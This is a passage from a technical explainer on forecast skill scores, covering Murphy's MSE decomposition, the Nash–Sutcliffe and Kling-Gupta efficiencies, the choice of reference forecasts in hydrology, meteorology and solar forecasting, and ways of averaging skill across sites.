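Murphy called the last term of the split the unconditional bias and the middle one the conditional bias. The conditional bias is zero only when α = r, which means that the straight line that best predicts the observations from the forecasts has a slope, r/α, of 1. On a line with that slope, a forecast 3 units above the average forecast corresponds to an observation 3 units above the average observation. If the slope is below 1, the forecasts are too extreme, so high forecasts tend to be too high and low ones too low, even if the average forecast is right.

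The parts can be very different for forecasts of the same stream:

| Forecasts | r² | Conditional bias term | Mean bias term | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream model | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.125 | 0.775 |
| Rival, always 1.2 too high | 1 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Persistence | 0.692 | 0.012 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | −3 |

The rival and persistence lose the same amount to mean bias. Removing that bias would make the rival perfect but would raise persistence's score only to 0.68, because the rest of its loss comes from failing to follow the flow. The forecasts in the last row fall while the stream rises, and their whole failure appears in the conditional bias term, where r = −1 and α = 1 give a penalty of 4.

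The formula also works for probabilities. The forecaster who says 0.2 or 0.8 has r = 0.4 and α = 0.6, so the skill is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12, as before. The underconfident forecaster who says 0.4 or 0.6 has α = 0.2 and loses the same 0.04, because α is now below r by as much as it was above. With only two stated probabilities, the conditional bias term captures all the unreliability, since a straight line can pass through any two points. When the relationship between stated probability and true frequency is curved, the curvature appears in the 1988 split as a lack of correlation.

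Murphy applied the method to operational forecasts of minimum temperature and the probability of precipitation to see how large the terms typically are. The method is still in use. According to the Met Office, the core of the standard verification system for long-range forecasts includes a mean squared error skill score and its decomposition. The software package climpred, which evaluates climate predictions, includes the score under Murphy's name.

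### Correlation as potential skill

The other two terms can only subtract from r², which is the skill the forecast would have after the best straight-line correction. A correlation therefore measures potential rather than actual skill. This matters in weather forecasting, where centres have long judged their models by the anomaly correlation, the correlation between forecast and observed departures from climatology. Subtracting the climatology first prevents predictable seasonal differences, such as colder winters, from raising the correlation.

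Murphy and Epstein split a skill score whose reference is the historical climatology. The historical mean usually differs from the mean of the test period, and this adds a term. For a constant historical mean c, and with d² = (c − ȳ)²/s_y², the skill is

S = [r² − (r − α)² − (z̄ − ȳ)²/s_y² + d²] / (1 + d²)

The stream's earlier record has a mean of 5, so d² is 1/8 and the skill is again (0.775 + 0.125)/1.125 = 0.8. For weather maps, where climatology varies from place to place, the same formula applies to departures from climatology instead of raw values, and r becomes the anomaly correlation.

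Murphy and Epstein applied the split to a small sample of one- to ten-day forecasts of geopotential height from a US medium-range model. Geopotential height is the altitude at which air pressure falls to a given value, and a map of it shows where the highs and lows are. After about four days, the actual skill was considerably below the potential skill, mainly because of large conditional biases. They describe this loss as the penalty for keeping features on the map that are no longer predictable. On day eight, a numerical model still produces highs and lows of realistic strength, but it often puts them in the wrong place.

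The anomaly correlation alone would not have revealed the problem with those forecasts. But "potential" is too strong a word if it suggests that the improvement is always available. Forecasters have to estimate the correction from past cases, and the line that fits one period best can make forecasts worse in the next, as it did in the stream's second week. r² also doesn't limit what a better model could do with the same data, since that model could have a higher correlation.

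### The reward for smooth forecasts

If the bias is zero and r is fixed, the split gives a skill of 2rα − α², which has slope 2r − 2α and is highest at α = r. Since correlations between real forecasts and observations are below 1, the best-scoring forecast varies less than the observations do, which is awkward for anyone who wants forecasts to look realistic.

A forecast as variable as the observations has α = 1 and a skill of 2r − 1. *On typical range, sensitivity, and normalization of Mean Squared Error* (2011) points out this linear relationship between the NSE and the correlation when the mean and variability both match. Shrinking the same forecast towards the mean until α = r raises the skill to r²:

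| Correlation | Skill with realistic variation | Skill after shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | −0.40 | 0.09 |

The gain from shrinking is (1 − r)², so it is negligible for an excellent forecast and large for a poor one. A forecast with realistic variation needs a correlation above 0.5 to beat the mean. Shrinking adds no information, because anyone who knows the scaling factor can undo it.

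In *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error*, Antonio (2026) derives the same optimum and connects it with what meteorologists call the double penalty. Suppose a storm will drop 10 mm of rain on one of two neighbouring grid squares, with equal chances, and leave the other dry. A forecaster who picks the right square has an MSE of 0. A wrong pick is penalised twice, once for forecasting rain that did not fall and once for missing rain that did, which gives an MSE of 100. The expected MSE is therefore 50, no better than forecasting no rain. Forecasting 5 mm on both squares gives an MSE of 25 every time, even though neither square ever gets 5 mm.

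Training machine-learned weather models to minimise squared error creates the same incentive. Antonio, citing Subich and colleagues (2025), notes that this loss encourages overly smooth forecasts. The further ahead a model forecasts, the less accurately it can predict a storm's position, and the more it can reduce its expected squared error by spreading the storm out. Such a model can therefore have a high skill score even if its maps contain no storm of realistic strength.

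If the user asked for the mean, 5 mm on both squares is the right answer. The mean of the possible outcomes always varies less than the outcomes themselves, unless the forecaster has complete information. This becomes a problem when someone reads the mean as a description of the coming weather, or feeds it into a flood model that responds to heavy rain. That user needs a probability forecast or an ensemble, in which each simulation can contain a full-strength storm and the differences between simulations show the uncertainty about its position.

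Meteorologists have also tried to reduce the double penalty by changing the score. Neighbourhood scores compare the fraction of grid squares with rain above a threshold in the area around each point, so a storm forecast in the adjacent square still gets partial credit. The Brier Divergence Skill Score applies a squared-error skill formula to these fractions, so the best α is again equal to r, with both now calculated from the fractions. For the older Fractions Skill Score, the best α also depends on how patchy the rain is. With an unbiased forecast and a correlation of 0.5, Antonio's formula gives a best α of 0.91 if the standard deviation of the observed fractions is three times their mean, and 0.65 if the two are equal. Both are closer to realistic variation than the Brier Divergence Skill Score's optimum of 0.5. However, forecasting rain over too large an area can raise the Fractions Skill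 Score. Antonio recommends first removing such biases by using percentile thresholds, which make the event equally common in the forecasts and the observations.

### From the NSE to the Kling-Gupta efficiency

Hydrologists had the same worry about models tuned to the NSE. Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009), in *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria*, start from Murphy's split and write it as

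NSE = 2rα − α² − βₙ²

where βₙ is the average bias divided by the standard deviation of the observed flow. This is the equation from the derivation before the last step. They prefer it because r, α and βₙ correspond to things a hydrologist cares about: the timing and shape of the flow, its spread, and its total volume.

They raise two objections to the NSE. First, it divides the bias by the spread of the flow, so on a river with a very variable flow a model can get the total volume badly wrong with little effect on its score. Second, tuning a model to the NSE pushes α towards r, which makes simulated floods too small. On the Pitten River in Austria, a model tuned this way had r = 0.86 and α = 0.90. The line predicting observed flow from simulated flow had a slope of 0.96, close to ideal. The line predicting simulated flow from observed flow had a slope of rα = 0.77, so when the river was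 10 units above its mean, the simulation was typically only about 8 above. The first slope matters to someone who has a forecast and wants to know what flow to expect, and the second to someone who wants to know whether the model will predict a flood when one occurs.

Gupta and colleagues' alternative, the KGE, is one minus the distance between the point (r, α, β), where β is the ratio of means, and (1, 1, 1), the point for a perfect simulation. With r fixed, the KGE is highest when α = 1, so it does not favour damped forecasts. If α and β are both 1, the KGE equals r.

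To compare the two scores, they applied a simple rainfall-runoff model with six adjustable parameters to 49 river basins in Austria. They tuned it to five years of daily flow in each basin, once for the highest NSE and once for the highest KGE, and tested both versions on the next three years.

| Result in the tuning period | Tuned to NSE | Tuned to KGE |
|---|---|---|
| Basins with α within 10% of 1 | 18% | 100% |
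| Basins with a bias above 10% | 16% | 0% |

The correlations were almost identical, and tuning to the KGE reduced the NSE only slightly. These results are not surprising, since the KGE increases as α and β approach 1. The three test years are better evidence. The models tuned to the KGE still had a median α close to 1, although it varied more between basins, while those tuned to the NSE continued to underestimate the variation. The median NSE of the models tuned to it fell from 0.76 in the tuning period to 0.59 in the test years, and the median KGE of the models tuned to the KGE fell from 0.86 to 0.72.

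In three basins, switching from the NSE to the KGE improved the correlation, the spread and the bias but lowered the NSE. Murphy's decomposition shows why. On the Zaya River, r rose from 0.714 to 0.733 and α rose from 0.871 to 1.026. The squared correlation rose from 0.510 to 0.537, but the conditional bias term grew from 0.025 to 0.086 because α had moved away from r. The bias was negligible in both cases, so the NSE fell from 0.484 to 0.452.

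### Why forecasting the mean scores about −0.41

The KGE of −0.41 for a constant forecast of the mean flow depends on setting the forecast's correlation with the observations to 0 by convention. The correlation is undefined, because calculating it requires dividing by the standard deviation of the forecasts, which is zero. Knoben and colleagues set it to 0 because a flat line has no relationship with the rises and falls of the river.

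The convention is reasonable, but the KGE depends heavily on it. The NSE needs no such convention because it multiplies r by α, which is zero for a constant forecast. If a model forecasts 5.98, 5.99, 6.00, 6.01 and 6.02 for the stream, the forecasts are nearly constant, but their correlation is 1 and their KGE is 0.005. The same forecasts in reverse order have a correlation of −1 and a KGE of −1.23. The NSE is 0.01 for the first set and −0.01 for the second, as one would expect when the two sets differ by at most 0.04 at any point.

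Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026), in *Kling-Gupta linear regression*, show that random numbers with the same mean and variance as the observations have an expected KGE of 0. Such numbers have r = 0, α = 1 and β = 1. Their NSE is −1, so their MSE is twice that of a constant forecast of the mean. The KGE therefore ranks random numbers above that constant forecast, while the NSE ranks them below it.

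Hydrologists who want zero to mean "no better than the benchmark" can put the KGE into the general skill formula, with a chosen benchmark as the reference and 1 as the optimum. With the mean flow as the benchmark, the stream model scores (0.826 + 0.414)/(1 + 0.414) = 0.88. Knoben and colleagues caution that the rescaled score doesn't show how much room there was for improvement. If the benchmark already has a KGE of 0.99, a rescaled score of 0.5 means the KGE rose by only 0.005.

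### Choosing between the two scores

No formula converts one score into the other. Knoben and colleagues created simulations for three catchments by adding a constant to the observed flow, so that r and α were exactly 1. The coefficient of variation in the table is the standard deviation of the flow divided by its mean.

| Coefficient of variation | Bias | NSE | KGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | +39% | −0.95 | 0.61 |
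| 2.06 | +40% | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 5.00 | +97% | 0.96 | 0.03 |

For these simulations, the KGE is one minus the relative bias, and the NSE is one minus the square of the ratio of the relative bias to the coefficient of variation. The first two rivers have nearly the same relative bias and KGE, but the NSE is very poor for one and excellent for the other. The last simulation has almost twice the true volume of water, yet its NSE is 0.96. Its error was only 0.7 mm a day, which might not matter to someone studying flood peaks but would be a serious problem for someone planning a reservoir.

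Tyralis and Papacharalampous prove that no linear model fit maximises both the NSE and the KGE unless it is perfect. Ordinary least squares maximises the NSE. To maximise the KGE, one multiplies the least-squares slopes by the standard deviation of the observations divided by that of the fitted values. This ratio is 1/r, where r is the correlation between the fitted values and the observations. The intercept is adjusted so that the mean prediction still equals the mean observation. This rescaling leaves the correlation unchanged and makes the predictions vary as much as the observations.

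Their simulation has a single predictor that explains little of the outcome, with a correlation of 0.287. The long-run values follow from the formulas for the two scores:

| Forecast | Variance | MSE | NSE | KGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.36 | 4.00 | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Highest KGE | 4.36 | 6.21 | −0.43 | 0.29 |
| Constant mean | 0 | 4.36 | 0 | −0.41 |

In this simulation, the least-squares line is the true mean of the outcome given the predictor, so no forecaster with the same information could expect a lower MSE. The KGE ranks the least-squares forecast below one with an MSE more than 50% higher. If the predictor were unrelated to the outcome, least squares would forecast the mean every time. Maximising the KGE would instead produce forecasts that vary as much as the outcome, and the KGE would be the same whether they rose or fell with the predictor.

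This is a strong argument against tuning to the KGE when the user wants the expected flow. It matters less when the correlation is high, as it usually is for simulations of river flow. After subtracting the stream model's average bias of 1, its NSE is 0.900 and its KGE is 0.95. The least-squares adjustment gives an NSE of 0.9025 and a KGE of 0.93, so the choice hardly matters. Some users also have good reason to prefer realistic variation. For example, a damped simulation will produce too few floods for someone counting how often a river overflows its banks.

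The KGE has another weakness because it compares averages. Cinkus, Mazzilli and colleagues (2023), in *When best is the enemy of good*, constructed a record with two identical floods. One simulation had the first flood at 75% of its true size and the second exactly right. The other also had the first at 75%, but made the second 20% too large. The first simulation is plainly better and has the higher NSE, but the second has the higher KGE. In the second simulation, the overestimate offsets the underestimate, bringing β from 0.88 to 0.98 and α from 0.89 to 1.01, while the correlation drops only from 0.99 to 0.96. These values give a KGE of about 0.84 for the first simulation and 0.95 for the second.

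Cinkus and colleagues repeated the comparison for more than 130,000 combinations of errors in the two floods. For every error in the first flood, some simulation that also had an error in the second had a higher KGE than the simulation with no error in the second. This never happened with the NSE, because squared errors cannot cancel.

Hydrologists have proposed many variants of the KGE. One from 2021 replaces the (β − 1)² term with βₙ², the bias term from the NSE. It gives the stream model a score of 1 − √(0.0025 + 0 + 0.125) = 0.64. Moving the zero mark of the gauge no longer changes the score. The variant reduces the problem of cancelling errors but doesn't remove it. Other variants change the weights. Counting the bias at a fifth of its usual weight would raise the KGE of Knoben and colleagues' third simulation from 0.03 to 0.81.

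No theorem establishes which weights are right. *Mean squared error, deconstructed* (2021), from the US Geological Survey, objects to composite scores in general because they are subjective and hard to interpret even when their components are clear. Gupta and colleagues presented the KGE to show what goes wrong when people tune models to squared error, not as an improved measure of performance. A KGE of 0.95 could come from a 5% error in volume or a correlation of 0.95, with the other components perfect in each case, and a hydrologist would fix these in different ways. Calculating the KGE already requires r, α and β, so reporting them next to the score takes no extra work.

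## Choosing the reference forecast

The stream model has a skill score of 0.775 against the mean of the test observations and 0.55 against persistence. The forecasts are the same in both cases, with an MSE of 1.8, but the test mean has an MSE of 8 and persistence has an MSE of 4. Readers therefore need to know the reference to interpret a skill score.

### Converting a score to a different reference

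Let A be a model and let B and C be two references, with the same loss and the same test set for all three. If the optimal loss is zero, each skill score is one minus a loss ratio, and loss ratios multiply:

L̄_A/L̄_C = (L̄_A/L̄_B) × (L̄_B/L̄_C)

The stream model's loss ratio to persistence is 1.8/4 = 0.45, and persistence's loss ratio to the test mean is 4/8 = 0.5. Their product is 0.225, which gives the skill of 0.775 again. Converting in the other direction means dividing. If S_AC is the skill of A against C, and so on, then

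S_AB = (S_AC − S_BC) / (1 − S_BC)

For the stream model, this is (0.775 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.55. Subtracting the skills without dividing would give 0.275, half the correct value. If the optimal loss is not zero, the same rules apply to each forecast's loss minus the optimal loss.

Switching to a different reference never changes the order of the models on a single test set, but it can change the signs of their scores and the apparent gaps between them. For example, if two models have MSE skills of 0.95 and 0.96 against climatology, the second has 20% less squared error than the first, so its skill is 0.2 when the first model is the reference.

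The effect can be large with real forecasts. *WeatherBench* (2020), a benchmark for machine-learned weather forecasting, includes a simple linear regression that predicts geopotential, the quantity behind geopotential height, about 5.5 km above sea level. Five days ahead, the regression has a root mean squared error of 783 m²/s². Its MSE skill depends on which simple forecast one compares it with:

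| Reference | Reference's root mean squared error (m²/s²) | MSE skill of the regression |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mean | 1,075 | 0.47 |
| Persistence | 1,033 | 0.43 |
| Mean for the calendar week | 816 | 0.08 |

The weekly mean has a skill of 0.42 against the overall mean, so the date alone could provide most of the regression's apparent skill.

### When persistence beats the mean

Murphy's 1992 paper, *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, starts from the general agreement that the reference should be the most accurate naive method. The most accurate method depends on how similar successive values are.

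Suppose that a series is stationary, meaning that its mean μ, its variance v and the correlation ρ between successive values do not change over time. Forecasting μ every time has an expected MSE of v. The error of persistence is the difference between two successive values, and the expected square of that difference is

v + v − 2ρv = 2v(1 − ρ)

Persistence has a lower MSE than the mean only if ρ exceeds 0.5. When ρ is 0, its MSE is twice that of the mean, because its error includes yesterday's chance departure from the mean as well as today's. Random draws from the climatological distribution have the same doubled MSE, which is one reason to agree with *Forecast verification* that random chance is usually not the best reference in meteorology.

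A combination of the two forecasts does better than either. Start from the mean and add a fraction a of yesterday's departure from it. The expected MSE is

v(1 + a² − 2aρ) = v(1 − ρ²) + v(a − ρ)²

The last term is zero when a = ρ, so the best combination is ρ times the last value plus (1 − ρ) times the mean, and its MSE is v(1 − ρ²).

| Correlation ρ | MSE of the mean | MSE of persistence | MSE of the best combination |
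|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | v | 2v | v |
| 0.5 | v | v | 0.75v |
| 0.8 | v | 0.40v | 0.36v |
| 0.95 | v | 0.10v | 0.098v |

This is the same as shrinking a forecast with realistic variation, because persistence varies as much as the observations and has a correlation of ρ with them.

Switching to the combination matters most when ρ is 0.5, where its MSE is 25% below that of both simple forecasts. At that value, a model with a skill of 0.4 against either simple forecast has a skill of 1 − 0.6/0.75 = 0.2 against the combination. When ρ is 0.8, a skill of 0.4 against persistence falls only to 0.33 against the combination. Murphy expected lower scores for many types of operational weather forecasts if meteorologists adopted the combination.

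A model can also beat both simple forecasts using only the correlation between successive values. If each departure from the mean is ρ times the previous one plus independent noise, the combination of the two is the best possible forecast from the series' own past. With ρ at 0.5, a model that used only that past could reach a skill of 0.25 against either the mean or persistence, but its long-run skill against the combination could not exceed 0.

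These are long-run results, and a short test can reverse them. Suppose the stream's earlier record, with its mean of 5, had a correlation of 0.8 between successive days. The combination would then forecast 4.2, 2.6, 4.2, 5.8 and 7.4. Its MSE would be 4.33, slightly worse than persistence's 4, because the stream kept rising after the first day while the combination pulled the forecasts towards 5.

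### How the choice changes with lead time

For forecasts h steps ahead, the relevant correlation is between values h steps apart. *Making reference solar forecasts with climatology, persistence, and their optimal convex combination* (2019) identifies this correlation as the main guide to choosing a reference. If the correlation is 0.8 after one day and shrinks by the same factor every day, it is 0.51 after three days and 0.41 after four. Persistence is then harder to beat than the mean up to three days ahead, and easier to beat from the fourth day on.

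In the *WeatherBench* results, the better reference forecast for air temperature near the ground changes between three and five days ahead. At three days, persistence has a root mean squared error of 3.00 °C, lower than the weekly mean's 3.19 °C. At five days, its error is 3.27 °C, and the weekly mean is better. For rainfall, the error of persistence at three days is already 1.37 times that of the overall mean, close to the limit of √2 (about 1.41) that follows from an MSE of 2v.

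*Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024), on a model that combines physics with machine learning, counts a forecast as useful only if its root mean squared error is below those of both persistence and climatology. According to the paper, the model's error should level off at the persistence limit far into the future if its simulated climate is realistic. Its MSE skill against climatology would then be −1. Single forecasts from the model would be useless as predictions at that range, although this score would not be a defect in a model meant to simulate realistic weather.

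For forecasts from 30 days to two years ahead, the World Meteorological Organization's *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)* sets climatology as the standard reference. Its 2007 text never recommends ordinary persistence for scores based on MSE, because it is too easy to beat. For some forecasts, it suggests damped persistence as an optional second reference. Damped persistence multiplies the latest departure from climatology by its correlation with the departure in the period being forecast, which is the same as the best combination of climatology and persistence. The rules exclude damped persistence as well for seasonal forecasts outside the tropics, where the character of year-to-year variation changes considerably from one season to the next.

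Ordinary persistence is very hard to beat for a series with a correlation of ρ = 0.95, so it is not always too easy a reference. The stronger reason to prefer damped persistence is that it takes almost no extra work and, with a good estimate of the correlation, is at least as accurate in the long run at every value of ρ.

### Removing the daily cycle from sunlight

The derivation assumes a constant mean, but average sunlight changes with the time of day. Even under a cloudless sky, sunlight at 9 a.m. is a poor forecast for noon. Solar power forecasters therefore divide the measured sunlight by the amount a cloudless sky would give at that time, and call the result the clear-sky index. If a sensor records 300 watts per square metre at 9 a.m. when a clear sky would give 400, the index is 0.75. "Smart persistence" assumes that the index stays the same. If a clear sky would give 900 at noon,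 the smart persistence forecast is 0.75 × 900 = 675, while ordinary persistence would forecast 300.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Predictability and forecast skill of solar irradiance over the contiguous United States*, apply the best combination of climatology and persistence to the index. They prefer this combination to climatology alone because it is much more accurate at short range. *A Meta-Analysis of Solar Forecasting Based on Skill Score* (2022) shows that the choice of reference can significantly change published scores, and recommends the same kind of reference, a weighted average of smart persistence and climatology.

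That meta-analysis also estimates that skill in solar forecasting has risen by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points a year. Changing the reference can easily have a larger effect. For example, a forecast might have a root-MSE skill of 30% against persistence when the correlation of the index is 0.5, the value at which the combination helps most. Its skill against the combination is then 1 − 0.70/√0.75, or 19%. The 11-point difference equals six to nine years of progress at the estimated rate, so a trend in published scores is hard to interpret if researchers also change their references over the years.

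Some references are stronger still. Voyant, Notton and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting*, compare six that require no training. One of them, ARTU, adds a second past value to the combination of the last value and the mean. The extra value helps unless the correlation falls by the same factor with each step, in which case it has no effect. ARTU and a blend of the other five methods did best at the sites they studied. They advise testing every available naive method, because the best one depends on the variable and the lead time.

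### Seasonal climatology for river flow

In some climates, the yearly cycle in river flow makes the test mean an easy reference to beat. In 1978, Garrick and colleagues were among the first to propose that a hydrological model should outperform seasonal climatology, the average flow for each calendar day over many years. Ruzzante, Knoben and colleagues (2026), in *High Nash–Sutcliffe Efficiencies conceal poor simulations of interannual variance in seasonal regimes*, calculated the NSE of this forecast at 20,338 stream gauges around the world.

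The NSE of seasonal climatology equals the seasonal share of the variance. Split each observation y into the average for its calendar day, s, and the departure from that average, e, which is also the forecast's error apart from its sign. For any one calendar day, the departures add up to zero over the years, so e is uncorrelated with s. As with a least-squares fit, the total variance is therefore Var(s) + Var(e), and

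NSE = 1 − Var(e)/Var(y) = Var(s)/Var(y)

For example, suppose a river has flows of 2 and 4 in two autumns and 8 and 10 in two springs. The seasonal averages are 3 and 9, with a variance of 9, and every flow is 1 away from its seasonal average. The total variance is 10, so the seasonal share of the variance is 0.9, and forecasting the seasonal average also gives an NSE of 0.9.

This value is too high, because each average includes the observation it is supposed to forecast. Ruzzante and colleagues forecast each year's flow as the average of all the other years. In the example, the forecast for one autumn is then the flow in the other. Every error doubles to 2, the MSE rises from 1 to 4, and the NSE falls to 0.6. The study required at least ten years of data, which makes the correction much smaller. With exactly ten years, it multiplies the errors by 10/9 and raises the MSE by 23%.

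The median NSE of seasonal climatology was 0.11, so on most rivers the time of year predicts very little about the flow. But the NSE was above 0.5 at 10% of the gauges and above 0.8 at some, mainly in places where snowmelt or a monsoon brings high water at about the same time each year. The true share of such rivers is probably higher, because tropical rainforest and monsoon climates produce 39% of the world's runoff but contain fewer than 2% of the catchments in the data.

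Ruzzante and colleagues then asked whether a high NSE in these places reflects good modelling. They divided flow into a seasonal part, an interannual part with variations slower than six months, and an irregular part with faster ones. On the Candeias River in Brazil, 86% of the variance is seasonal, while on the Oued Kert in Morocco, which flows only intermittently, 90% is irregular. A model's overall NSE is the average of its NSEs for the three parts, weighted by their shares of the variance. A model can therefore score well on the Candeias just by reproducing the seasonal part.

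They applied this split to existing simulations from eleven models that represent physical processes, six neural networks and one hybrid. All 18 models had a higher overall NSE in catchments where the season accounted for more than half of the variance, but 16 of them had a lower NSE for the interannual part there. A separate comparison covered 13 models and 41 yearly statistics, such as the lowest flow of the year and the average flow in each month. In 80% of the combinations of model and statistic, the simulated values followed the observed ups and downs less closely in the highly seasonal catchments.

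Part of the gap in the interannual NSE may come from its small denominator where flow changes little from year to year. Ruzzante and colleagues acknowledge that interannual variation is probably easier to simulate where there is more of it. Sparse weather stations in mountains and the tropics could also contribute. Neither explanation makes the models more useful for predicting the effects of climate change. Those predictions depend on year-to-year variation, and the overall NSE does not show how poorly many models simulate it.

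Tyralis and Papacharalampous propose two references for scoring many series at once. The first is each series' own mean, which gives the average NSE. The second is a single sequence of forecasts used for all the series, chosen to have the lowest average loss ratio. If each series is one year of flow on the same river, this sequence is a seasonal climatology that gives more weight to years with little variation. It follows the seasons but, unlike each year's own mean, cannot adjust to a wet or dry year, so either reference can be harder to beat.

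### Testing fixed grades for the NSE

Hydrologists often grade models on a fixed scale, for instance by calling any NSE above 0.5 satisfactory. At a tenth of the gauges in the Ruzzante study, a table of average flows for each calendar date would exceed that threshold without any rainfall data or model.

Suppose that a model has an NSE of 0.85 on a river where seasonal climatology scores 0.80. By the conversion rule, the model's skill against seasonal climatology is

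(0.85 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.25

The model's squared error is only a quarter lower than that of seasonal climatology. On a river where seasonal climatology has an NSE of 0.11, the median in the study, a model with a lower NSE of 0.60 would improve more on climatology, with a skill of 0.55 against it.

| NSE of seasonal climatology | Skill against it of a model with NSE 0.5 | Skill against it of a model with NSE 0.85 |
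|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | −1.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | −4.00 | −0.50 |

In the third row, the "satisfactory" model has two and a half times the squared error of seasonal climatology. The grade is also too strict for other rivers. Seibert and colleagues found that in some catchments even a model tuned to the river scores below 0.5, so a failing grade there reflects the river and its data more than the modeller. Ruzzante and colleagues likewise advise against using the same thresholds everywhere.

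A fixed threshold can still be useful for a narrow purpose, such as deciding whether simulations of one river are accurate enough for a particular reservoir, but it should be based on how much error the reservoir's operator can tolerate. A general-purpose grade has no such basis, and comparing the model with seasonal climatology requires only a few years of past flow data.

### References for machine-learned weather forecasts

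Machine-learned weather models raise the same problem, because the time of year and the latest weather already predict a good deal. *Energy-Aware Earth System Science* (2026), which compares the skill of prediction systems with their energy use, takes climatology as its reference. For each weather model, it divides the MSE of five-day forecasts of geopotential height at the 500-hectopascal pressure level by the MSE of climatology. The errors come from published WeatherBench 2 results for the whole globe in 2020. WeatherBench 2 is the successor to *WeatherBench*.

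Climatology is a sensible choice at this range. In the original *WeatherBench* results for the same level, the weekly mean was clearly more accurate than persistence after five days, so persistence would have been easier to beat. The loss ratio shows how much of climatology's squared error each model removes. It does not show how well the models predict rain or damaging winds, or whether the forecasts are realistic or just smooth. A global average also pools places with very different climates. If all the models have small loss ratios, their skills against climatology will be close together, so dividing one model's ratio by another's is more informative.

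The paper then converts the ratio into a score that is always greater than 0 and at most 1, so 0 no longer marks the level of climatology, and a forecast worse than climatology still gets a positive score. The final measure divides this score by energy use. Climatology itself could rank near the top, because looking up an average takes almost no computing.

At longer ranges, the choice is harder because even good forecasts are only slightly better than climatology. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) evaluates AI models trained on 10,000 years of simulated climate, including their forecasts of average weather over the seven days centred four weeks ahead. It compares the forecasts' continuous ranked probability scores with those of a probabilistic climatology, a distribution based on past weather, and adds damped persistence as a second baseline. For each place, damped persistence takes the average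 departure from climatology over the seven days before the forecast and multiplies it by a factor fitted to past data.

Damped persistence is a useful second baseline because a forecast can beat historical climatology for reasons that have little to do with predicting weather. Suppose warming has raised the mean temperature by half a standard deviation since the historical period. If v is the variance about the new mean, climatology's MSE is v + 0.25v, and a constant forecast of the new mean has an MSE skill of 1 − 1/1.25 = 0.2. Damped persistence gains part of this advantage, since last week's departure from climatology includes the warming. An AI model that beats climatology but not damped persistence may have learned little more than that recent years are warm and that unusual weather tends to last.

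For probability forecasts, the reference also needs a sensible spread. In one comparison, *Long-Range Distillation* takes the mean forecast from a simple statistical model and scores it with two different spreads. If the outcome is normally distributed, forecasting its exact mean with no uncertainty gives a continuous ranked probability score 41% higher, and so worse, than forecasting the full distribution. A single-number persistence forecast is therefore an unfairly weak reference for an ensemble.

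### Simple and strong references

A strong reference is useful because a weak one gives models credit for what anyone could have predicted. Voyant and colleagues set three requirements. A reference should work with any kind of data and need no special knowledge, and if several naive methods qualify, the forecaster should use the most accurate. The first two requirements limit the third, since a slight gain in accuracy doesn't justify an elaborate reference.

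Strong references also have drawbacks. The combination requires an estimate of the correlation, and seasonal climatology requires choices about which years to include and how much to smooth the averages. Two papers may use different forecasts under the name "climatology", in which case their scores are not comparable. The test mean avoids this problem because everyone calculates it the same way.

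A strong reference also lowers the highest attainable simplified skill score, which Liu and colleagues call predictability. Suppose a series has ρ = 0.8 and the best attainable forecast, which also uses other data, has an MSE of 0.18v. Predictability is 0.82 against the mean but only 0.50 against the combination, whose MSE is 0.36v. A model with an MSE of 0.27v has a simplified skill of 0.73 against the mean and 0.25 against the combination. The 0.25 looks poor, although the model has achieved half of the attainable reduction in MSE relative to the combination.

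The reference should also suit the model's purpose. Daily river flow often changes slowly, and if the correlation between successive days is 0.95, persistence has an NSE of 0.90. A simulation with an NSE of 0.85 would then have a skill of −0.5 relative to persistence, which is a good reason to reject it for tomorrow's flood warning. But an engineer who wants to know how the river would respond to a new dam or a drier climate has no measurement of yesterday's flow under those conditions, so they cannot use persistence. On a river without a gauge, seasonal climatology is not available either.

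The most useful practice is to report the model's loss alongside the losses of a simple reference and the strongest naive forecast available to the user. Readers can then calculate the model's skill against either, and anyone with a better reference can score it on the same test set.

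## Averaging and comparing skill across places

Forecasters usually test a model at many places, so they have a model loss and a reference loss for each river, weather station or grid square. They can combine these into a single skill score in several ways, and the results can differ by a factor of three. Suppose that a model has the following losses at two sites, with an optimal loss of zero at both:

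| Site | Model loss | Reference loss | Loss ratio | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 90 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

### Three summaries of the same results

The average of the two skills is (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.30. Adding the losses before dividing gives 1 − (1 + 90)/(2 + 100) = 0.11. A third method subtracts the geometric mean of the loss ratios from one. For two numbers, the geometric mean is the square root of their product, so this gives 1 − √(0.5 × 0.9) = 0.33.

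The average skill counts every site equally, so it is the skill to expect at a site picked at random from the list. The skill from summed losses is the share of the reference's total loss that the model removes. An electricity company that pays the same price per unit of forecast error at all its solar plants would want this number. This skill is an average of the site skills weighted by their reference losses: (2 × 0.5 + 100 × 0.1)/102 = 0.11. Site B has 98% of the weight, so the model's much higher skill at site A has little effect on the result.

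The geometric mean of the loss ratios is the factor by which the model typically multiplies the reference's loss. Here it is 0.67, because 0.67 × 0.67 is about equal to 0.5 × 0.9. The resulting score is never lower than the average skill, since a geometric mean cannot exceed the ordinary mean. The two are equal only if every site has the same loss ratio.

Summing losses makes sense only if they are in the same units. If someone recorded site A's flow in litres per second and site B's in cubic metres per second, site A's squared errors would be a million times larger and the summed skill would rise to almost 0.5. The other two summaries would not change, because units cancel within each site's loss ratio.

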